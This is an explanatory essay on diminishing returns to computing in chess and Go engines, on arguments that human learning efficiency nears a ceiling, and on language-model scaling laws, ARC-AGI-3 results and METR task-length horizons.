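These ratings come from games between engines, so they aren't strictly comparable with human ratings. An engine at about the level of a strong grandmaster gained more than 100 points from each doubling of computing, while the strongest engine gained between 15 and 38. Stockfish's developers got a similar result with an older version of their engine, which gained 218 points from eight times as much computing, or about 73 per doubling. With Stockfish 8, doubling the time for a whole game from 45 to 90 seconds added 14 points, though the test had only 100 games.

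In *The New Chess World Champion*, an essay from about the end of 2014, the computer scientist and chess master Kenneth Regan wrote that the estimated value of a doubling had fallen from 50 points to about 30 in ten years. Blass (2026) wrote in a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that by March 2026 the top engines were gaining "almost 0" points. Another forum member replied that if extra time added nothing, one could halve the time repeatedly without weakening the engine. Repeated halving must eventually weaken any engine, but extra time could add almost nothing to one that already plays almost perfectly.

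### Near-perfect play and the effect of draws

An engine that never made a mistake could not improve, so playing strength must eventually level off. Andy Jones found this pattern in 2021 in Hex, a board game without draws. On small boards, Hex programs gained about 500 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power until they played perfectly, and then stopped improving.

Draws are a second cause of flattening in chess. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and a small mistake usually isn't enough to lose. Suppose that the better of two engines wins 10 per cent of their games, loses 5 per cent and draws the rest. Its score is 52.5 per cent, which corresponds to a rating lead of 17 points. If both engines become a tenth as likely to lose a game, the better one wins 1 per cent and loses 0.5 per cent, and its lead falls to less than 2 points, even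 though it is still half as likely to lose as its rival.

Regan used the same arithmetic to show that draws cap ratings. If a person rated 2,800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine and loses the others, the engine scores 99 per cent, and its rating can't exceed 3,600 however well it plays. To reach 4,000, it could concede no more than one draw in 500 games.

Data from Stockfish's developers help to separate the two causes. They played Stockfish 17, from 2024, against Stockfish 14, from 2021, first with 10 seconds per game and then with a minute (plus a small extra allowance for each move). To reduce the number of draws, they used openings that favour one side, with each engine playing both sides in turn. The newer engine led by 165 points in the short games and 164 in the long ones. In games from balanced positions, where draws were more common, its lead shrank from 108 points to 72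 with the extra time.

They also found that the older engine needed about six times as long to match the newer one in the short games, and about 16 times as long in the longer ones. By this measure the newer engine's advantage grew, although its rating lead from balanced positions fell by a third. Much of the apparent flattening among top engines therefore comes from draws. Some of it is probably real, but ordinary ratings can't show how much, because nobody knows what rating a perfect player would have.

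### Handicap matches as a second scale

Another way to measure an engine's strength is to remove some of its pieces before the game and see whether it can still win. A game that starts from a losing position is less likely to end in a draw, so a handicap can show differences in strength that are hard to see in ordinary games. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several engines, gives values for these handicaps. If the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, a missing knight counts as about 3 at the start of the game, a rook 4 and a queen 8.

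Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov in 1997 with no handicap on either side. In 2007 the engine Rybka defeated the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest despite starting every game a pawn down, but in 2008 it started a knight down against a weaker master and lost all four games. A knight was still too large a handicap in 2020, when the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1.

The engine Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, then improved quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes matches against two grandmasters with almost identical ratings. David Navara won the first in March 2024. By December the developers had trained a network specially for games with a missing piece, and Leela beat Awonder Liang in the second match. In games of three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela's score rose from 25 per cent against Navara to 80 per cent against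 Liang.

Extra time helps human players a great deal. Joel Benjamin, who had advised the Deep Blue team in 1997, narrowly won a slow match in January 2025 against the engine Leela, which started without a knight, as Kaufman reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The next day Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, played fast games with the same handicap and did not win any. Hikaru Nakamura did better than most elite players against the same version of Leela; others in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games, according to a post quoted in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025). Nakamura expected a rook to help far more than a knight, but he lost that match too, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

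| Date | Human side | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 3 out of 10 |
| December 2024 | Liang | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 out of 14 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 out of 8 |
| January 2025 | Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5 out of 9 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14 out of 16 |
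| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 out of 14 |
| November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 out of 31 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14 out of 34 |

The March 2026 games were part of an open challenge that offered $300 to anyone who outscored Leela over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, was the only one to do so, and that two other grandmasters and nine international masters tried at the same speed and failed. In the slow games in Jerusalem, players who started a rook ahead beat Leela only when they played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as judged by Stockfish, and some lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

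From these results, the Leela Chess Zero team estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. If each further 200 points reduced the fair handicap by a pawn, a champion rated 2,800 would need about two pawns. This rough estimate is close to the 2.4 pawns given in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, which uses the chess figure to guess how far human forecasters are from the best possible. The essay puts the handicap at one pawn when machines first overtook people, and reports no clear sign of a plateau yet.

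The Jerusalem games also allow a rough estimate of how much people gain from more thinking time. Leela moved quickly at both speeds, but when playing without a rook, it performed about 600 points worse against people with 90 minutes than against people with three. In a 60-move game, players at the slower speed have 24 times as long, or 4.6 doublings, so people gained about 130 points per doubling. Using the more usual estimate of a 500-point difference, they gained 109. Engines near the human frontier gain about as much from a doubling of time. However, the two groups of people were very different: the fast games were played by elite grandmasters and the slow ones mostly by young amateurs.

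Handicaps are also an imperfect scale of engine strength, because part of the progress since 2024 is skill at setting problems for people rather than progress towards perfect play. A reply in the thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024) explains that Leela's knight-odds network picks moves that score well against an opponent of human strength, which may not be the best moves against another engine. It also has to limit its search to keep this style. Kaufman disputes that the method works only on people, because avoiding exchanges is sound for the side with fewer pieces against any opponent, but agrees that the advantage is probably smaller against ordinary engines.

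### Faster computers and better programs

Testers can separate the effects of hardware and software by running a new program at the speed of an old machine. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, had a rating of about 3,400 on a 2020 computer. When a tester slowed it to the speed of a 1997 home computer, its rating was still about 3,000, well above Kasparov's. By the same estimate, it would have matched him on a 1994 home computer. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with hundreds of custom chips to match him in 1997.

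Engines also improve when the hardware stays fixed and only the program changes. In very fast games on identical machines, Stockfish gained between 550 and 660 points from version 7, in 2016, to version 15, in 2022, depending on the openings. At 70 points per doubling of computing power, matching this gain with hardware alone would take eight or nine doublings, or several hundred times as much computing power. Roughly 200 of those points came with version 12 in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

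These software gains do not flatten as the gains from thinking time do. With openings that favour one side, the last three releases in the test added 71, 77 and 74 points. With balanced openings, the last release added clearly less than each of the two before it, as the growing share of draws would lead us to expect. But developing better programs also takes computing power, because Stockfish's developers test changes over tens of thousands of games and train the network on enormous numbers of positions. Doubling the computing power used to find a better program may now improve play much more than doubling the existing program's thinking time.

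### Go: a longer climb and a faster crossing

Regan's essay compares games by their "depth", a measure from the psychologist László Mérő. Depth is the number of steps in skill from a beginner to the world champion, where a player scores 75 per cent against someone one step below. Chess has a depth of about 11 and Go 25. Regan calculated that Go players might stay ahead of computers for 99 years if Go engines improved at the pace faster hardware had been improving chess engines, but warned against counting on this because better algorithms had brought sudden jumps in chess.

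In 2013 one of the best Go programs needed a four-stone handicap to beat a former Japanese champion. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 without a handicap, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Those two matches were five months apart, whereas chess programs had taken about nine years to get from beating a grandmaster to beating the world champion. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, after giving him a two-stone handicap.

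More hardware brought diminishing returns in Go as well. In DeepMind's 2016 tests, going from one graphics processor to two added 557 points to AlphaGo's rating, while going from 8 to 176, about four and a half doublings, added only 250. A better design raised the rating far more. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, reached 5,185 in 2017 on four of Google's AI chips, while the version that beat Lee had reached 3,739 on 48. Draws can't explain the diminishing returns here, since Go's usual scoring rules make them almost impossible.

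People also improved once they had stronger programs to learn from. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had barely changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo, and professionals began to play more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position. Human players had been missing good ideas that they could use once a machine had found them, so the plateau before 2016 was not the limit of what human brains can do at Go. The level of the best human play depends partly on what people have discovered so far.

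### Free practice and fixed rules

Chess and Go are unusually favourable to machines. The rules are complete and every game ends in a definite result within minutes, so a program can turn computing power directly into experience by playing millions of games against itself. A surgeon or a chief executive may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and cannot replay it. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten raised this objection to its comparison with forecasting. The reply was that easy practice affects how quickly a machine can improve, not how far the best people are from perfect play. That is fair, but the size of the gap in one game is still weak evidence about the gap in medicine or politics.

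A flat curve, where extra thinking brings no improvement, can mean either that a player is close to perfection or that the answer is out of reach with any feasible amount of thinking. Blass imagines a game in which the players make 20 moves on a chessboard, and White then wins if the number of possible 50-move continuations is even. If counting them takes a day, an engine with two hours plays no better than one with an hour, and both choose their moves almost at random.

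Even in a closed game, a very high rating does not rule out basic errors. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. The program learned to surround groups of stones in a way that KataGo misjudged, and it won most of its games against KataGo despite being a poor player otherwise. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top engine. A rating is based on results against an engine's usual opponents, so it may not reflect a flaw that only an unusual opponent would exploit.

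## The proposal that learning efficiency has a ceiling close to people

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games of Go against itself to reach its full strength. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this difference matters more than the program's rating when judging its intelligence. A developer can raise a program to almost any level of skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge, so he looks at how little of either a learner needs to reach a given level.

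### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills across a range of tasks. The definition accounts for the learner's prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

He measures that last quantity by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that can do a task well is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the shortest program that fits the practice examples needs another 300 bits to write the 1,000-bit program. The task's "generalization difficulty" is then 300/1,000, or 0.3. Roughly, the final measure divides this difficulty by the sum of the learner's prior knowledge and experience, and averages the result over many tasks. A learner that needs 0.2 of prior knowledge and 0.4 of experience scores 0.5 on this task. Another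 that needs 0.2 and 1.0 scores 0.25, even if both end up equally skilled.

In March 2026 Chollet applied this idea to forecasts of superintelligence. He wrote on social media that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, since further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. He granted that even clever individuals are not quite at the bound, and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thought people could get most of these advantages from external tools, such as notebooks and computers. He had been more cautious in 2019, when he saw "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound".

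Chollet had already argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible, though he relied less on a ceiling in the brain than on the brain's surroundings. He argued that every intelligence is specialised for some range of problems, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. He also argued that a better brain alone would add little, because what people achieve also depends on their upbringing and on the knowledge and tools of their civilisation. He pointed to people with very high IQs who achieve nothing exceptional, but the studies of high scorers described earlier found that achievement keeps rising with ability. He also noted that science already improves itself, because discoveries give researchers better tools, but in his view it advances at a roughly constant pace.

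Yudkowsky replied within weeks that the "no free lunch" theorem averages over every logically possible world, most of which are random noise. Because the actual world is orderly, he argued, one learner can be better than another at nearly every problem that anyone will meet. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, but people have used them to reach the Moon, and a chimpanzee raised among people does not learn to do the same. He also argued that science, unlike a self-improving AI, leaves the thinker's brain unchanged. The chimpanzee comparison is a good answer to the claim that surroundings matter more than brains, but it does not show how much a brain better than ours would add.

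The 2026 argument works only if learning efficiency has a maximum and people are close to it. There could be a maximum that people are far from. Suppose a research team needs 100 patients to find out which of two drugs works better. If an ideal learner would need 80, perfect efficiency would reduce each trial by 20 patients, which is useful but not revolutionary. If an ideal learner would need 10, medicine could test ten times as many drugs with the same number of patients.

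### Why a maximum exists

A Bayesian predictor starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one a weight. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. Its next forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version that considers every hypothesis a computer could run. Each extra bit in the length of a hypothesis's program halves its starting weight.

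Solomonoff later proved a limit on the total error this predictor makes while learning a random process that generates zeros and ones, provided a computer program could calculate the process's true probabilities. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predictor's probability of a one and the true probability. Over an infinitely long sequence, the expected sum of these errors is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 × K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process.

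The proof starts from the fact that the true process is one of the hypotheses, with an initial weight of about 2^(−K). The predictor's probability for the whole sequence therefore can't fall below 2^(−K) times the true probability, so it loses at most K bits over any length of time relative to someone who knows the true process. An error of size e at one step adds at least (2 / ln 2) × e² bits to this loss on average, so the squared errors add up to at most K × ln 2 / 2.

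If K is 1,000, the total squared error is at most 347. Over a million predictions, the average squared error is below 0.00035, a typical miss of about two percentage points. On average, the predictor will miss by ten points or more at most about 35,000 times, however long the sequence continues. After that, there is almost no room for improvement, because no forecast can beat the true probabilities.

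So Chollet is right that there is a limit to what a learner can extract from data. The theorem gives no estimate of how close people are to that limit. It also doesn't set one maximum for all learners, because a learner that starts with the right hypothesis would make no errors. This is why Chollet's definition has to count prior knowledge. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by a fixed amount, which is negligible over a very long sequence but can be large compared with the few examples in a puzzle.

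Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor. It would have to determine which programs eventually produce the next digit and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. A real machine can only approximate the predictor, getting closer by running more programs for longer, and it cannot determine how close it is. A faster machine can therefore test more hypotheses against the same data, and so may learn more from each observation. This weakens the separation between intelligence and speed that Chollet's argument relies on.

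### How much language a child and a model need

Language gives the most familiar comparison of data efficiency. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a model it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is roughly 27 trillion words. That is 270,000 times as much as the child hears. (The companies with the strongest models rarely publish such figures.)

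The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. A child also sees and handles the things people talk about, and has a brain that evolved to learn. Qwen3 handles more than a hundred languages and dialects and knows far more facts than any child. Developers have also had little reason to use less text while it was easy to get. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best entry learned from 100 million words and did better on tests of grammar and language understanding than some models trained on trillions. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned to solve visual puzzles from scratch. It trained on only about a thousand puzzles for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, yet it solved 44 per cent of a test set that large language models had done poorly on for years.

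A human lead of this size shows that current training methods are far from the maximum, but not that people are near it. A very rough check is to compare the information in what a child hears with what the child eventually knows about the language. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult speaker of English has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, nearly all of it about the meanings of words. At about 5 bits per word, 100 million words contain 500 million bits, or 40 times as much. An ideal learner might therefore need much less speech than a child hears. But most of those 500 million bits are about topics such as dinner and the weather rather than about English, so the true factor could be much smaller than 40.

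### ARC-AGI-3: from below 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months

Chollet has also tried to measure learning efficiency directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, publishes a series of tests built on his definition. The third, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys to press, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

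The score compares the number of actions a player needs to finish each level on first meeting the game with the number people need. The ratio is squared, as The Decoder explained at the launch, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Some of the gap between the early and late scores below therefore comes from squaring the ratio.

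| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists smaller models from the same autumn that still score below 6 per cent.

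A score of 100 per cent means matching a typical successful member of the public, who falls well short of the best human players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public tried the games at a centre in San Francisco, and that at least two people solved each game. On the 25 games with published results, only 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) reached the end. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player, but changed this in April because one lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could meet.

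Even so, the results count against the idea that people are near a ceiling. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. No system could have halved the number of actions if typical players had already been close to the minimum. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

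Chollet could reply that he was speaking of smart people, and ARC Prize has not compared Astra with the best players. A better reply is that the test counts only actions. It leaves out the model's reasoning between moves and everything the model learned before the test, whereas his definition divides by prior knowledge and experience. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that companies can generate millions of practice puzzles similar to a test, and that a model trained on them hardly needs to adapt. This probably happened with the two earlier tests in the series. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used their number code for colours in its reasoning without being told it. The new test keeps most of its games private and makes them unlike the public ones, but a model could still have far more experience of games of this general kind than the people tested in San Francisco.

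People also still use far less energy than AI systems. The Astra run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000. ARC Prize estimated that the energy a human brain uses to play one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Memory made a surprisingly large difference. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7 per cent. When it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condensed long records instead of losing them, it reached 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar gain for GPT-5.6 in July. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the same model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use the program to plan. With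 extra thinking time on the games where it did badly at first, its score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent. The model had not changed in any of these cases. Chollet says people can make up for limited memory with tools, and evidently models can too. But if better memory can raise a poor score to an excellent one, the test cannot easily separate memory from learning efficiency.

### Kinds of problem that brains did not evolve for

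People could be near the limit of learning efficiency on familiar problems and far from it on others. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but thinks they do so only on the problems our ancestors faced, such as following the relations within a small group. People can consider about seven things together, so they look for simple patterns among a few variables. A notebook can store 500 variables, but the reader still has to compare them a few at a time and may never see a pattern that involves all of them.

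Chollet's 2019 paper supports much of this. People solve two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones with difficulty, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. Chollet compared the mind to the body, which can climb mountains and swim across lakes but would not survive in most of the universe. He also wrote that external aids and collaboration make people more general only by degrees, which fits poorly with his later suggestion that tools give people most of the advantages machines have.

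Towell's main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in which thousands of atoms affect one another. Biologists with supercomputers had worked on this for decades without finding a general solution. The example is weak evidence about learning efficiency, since AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures, far more than any biologist could study. It does show that a machine can find patterns that people with notebooks and ordinary software had missed. If AlphaFold counts as a tool that people use, and so does every other AI system, then "people with tools" can match any machine by definition, and the claim no longer implies a limit on what AI could do.

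### If the ceiling is near: speed, copies and Noah Smith's argument

Chollet's definition of intelligence excludes speed, memory and copying, so a ceiling on intelligence in his sense does not limit what machines can achieve through these other advantages. A machine that learned exactly as much from each experience as a person does, but ran 100 times as fast, could gain 30 years of experience in under four months if that experience came from reading or simulation. Copying also makes inefficient learning matter less, because a company has to train a model only once. Qwen3 was trained on 27 trillion words, but divided among a million copies, that is 27 million words each, fewer than a child hears.

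The economics writer Noah Smith takes the possibility of a nearby ceiling seriously. He had suggested in 2025 that people might already be close to the best possible at a few things, such as drawing patterns from sparse data and exercising judgement. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics, in Smith's example, but like any fairly clever person when choosing where to have lunch. Perhaps no amount of intelligence would improve the choice much. (For some questions, such as who will win an election, the available information may also leave errors that no thinker could remove.)

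In 2026 Smith argued that AI could transform production even with such a ceiling. His simplest reason is that the number of human minds depends on birth rates, while companies can build more data centres and robots with their earnings. Machines no cleverer than people would then increase output as earlier machinery did, by giving each person more equipment to work with. This argument doesn't depend on any gain in learning efficiency, but it applies only to work that extra workers can speed up.

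He also expects AI to gather practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. According to Smith, no single employee knows how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many people. Chinese refiners of rare-earth metals have built up a similar advantage over four decades. A competitor could fit its own plant and workers with sensors and have an AI search the records for small improvements to try. This requires processing a lot of data quickly rather than exceptional insight. Each improvement would still need a trial on a real production line, so the competitor might catch up in years rather than decades, but probably not in days.

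Smith suggests that some patterns in nature are too complex for any person to grasp or explain, but regular enough for a machine to use. He calls them "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind conversation without much success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone extracting such rules. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air might be similar. If they are, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary tools can keep up with machines, because members of a group have to put what they know into words that the others can follow. Language and proteins are encouraging examples, but machines had enormous records of both to learn from, while economists have only one world economy to observe.

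By November, Smith had come to doubt that debates about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

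## Language models: small accuracy gains and longer tasks

Language models learn inefficiently, and developers have compensated by training them on far more text than any person could read. Forecasters disagree about how much each further increase in spending will improve the models. Both sides can cite the same results, because progress appears to be stopping when measured by accuracy but continues steadily when measured by the length of tasks the models can complete.

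### What ten times the computing power buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, meaning the total computing work that goes into training. Their exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their model Chinchilla outperformed one four times its size that had taken about as much compute to train. Developers have since changed their methods a great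 deal, but they still use a formula of this kind:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant. E is the irreducible error, the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, mostly at the research institute Epoch AI, corrected one of the 2022 fits. They estimated E at about 1.82, and their fit implies an α of about 0.18 for a developer who divides compute well between model size and text. The values differ somewhat for other kinds of text and model.

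With these numbers, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.98, which is 0.16 above the minimum. Ten times the compute multiplies that excess by 10^(−0.18), or 0.66, which lowers the loss to 1.93. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.89. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.054 and the second by 0.036, even though the second adds ten times as much compute. Halving the excess takes about 47 times the compute.

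Since 2024, developers have used compute in two other ways. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model when its answer passes a check, for instance when a program it wrote runs correctly. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute used for either method. Both methods therefore have diminishing returns too. But developers had used little compute on them before, so large proportional increases at first took little additional compute, and models improved much faster than the old formula alone would have predicted.

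### From accuracy to length

Sceptics sometimes illustrate a collapse in returns with a model whose accuracy rises from 50 per cent to 75, then 87.5, then 93.75. Each improvement halves the number of mistakes, but the gains shrink from 25 percentage points to 12.5 and then 6.25. If each halving needs at least as much investment as the last, later investments appear to bring smaller returns.

Suppose a task is a chain of steps and every step has to succeed. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to 0.5 and solving for t gives the task length the model completes half the time, t = ln(0.5) / ln(p). Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length it completes 80% of the time.

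| Accuracy per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps finished with 50% probability | Steps finished with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 1 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 87.5% | 12.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 93.75% | 6.25 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 5.25 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 | 223 |

The last improvement adds less than one percentage point of accuracy per step, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with a 50 per cent success rate. When mistakes are rare, that task length, in steps, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

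Returns still diminish under this arithmetic. If the error rate fell as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.18, the length of tasks models can complete would grow as a power law with the same exponent. Ten times the compute would then allow tasks about 1.5 times as long. The 0.18 is only an illustration, because errors on a task differ from errors in predicting text. Returns would diminish gradually, and task length would grow exponentially over time only if developers kept multiplying their compute.

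### Recovery and clustered mistakes

The formula makes three assumptions that are not quite true: that a model never corrects a mistake, that mistakes are independent, and that the error rate stays the same throughout the task.

People constantly recover from small errors, such as picking up the wrong cup. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy on each step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Better checking can therefore help as much as raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9 per cent.

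Clustered mistakes can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model makes an error on 0.1 per cent of steps in half of its tasks, and on 10 per cent in the other half. It completes half of all tasks at a length of about 33 steps. Making errors ten times rarer in the easy half raises that length only to about 50 steps, because the hard tasks still nearly always fail. The tenfold gain in the table depends on reducing errors in the steps that most limit the task length.

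The mistakes of real agents (AI systems that work through a task with tools) do cluster on particular tasks. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The result varied from one attempt to the next only on the remaining third, so repeated attempts would help only with those tasks.

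### A test of execution alone

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how the error rate changes during a long task. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave each model everything it needed to know. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it got one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

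When the models answered without reasoning first, all except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But the best, Qwen3-32B, was right less than half the time within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would have lasted 69 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to diminish with size, although the team had at most four sizes from any one family and did not try to fit a scaling law.

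The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell somewhat even when the record had no mistakes, which suggests that long inputs are hard in themselves. It fell much further as the share of mistakes grew, and this effect persisted in larger models. Models learn to continue a text in the same pattern, so a record full of errors probably makes another error more likely.

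Models completed far more steps in a single turn when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. By the formula, completing about five times as many steps requires an error rate about a fifth as high. If Claude made one mistake in 1,000 steps, GPT-5 would make one in roughly 5,000. On a test of single steps, Claude would then score 99.90 per cent and GPT-5 99.98 per cent, a difference few people would notice on a chart.

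A short computer program could do these sums without mistakes, so the lengths have little value in themselves. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model can fail a long task even when it is able to do every part of it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses more realistic work to measure how long a task they can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) starts from a similar observation, that agents often have the skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

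The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, though the agent usually finishes several times faster.

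GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. The pace has been faster since then. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, using some tasks far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have horizons of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

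*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar trend on a different set of tasks, unusual machine-learning problems. Time horizons doubled every 4.8 months, rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The length of the horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks, but both trends are exponential.

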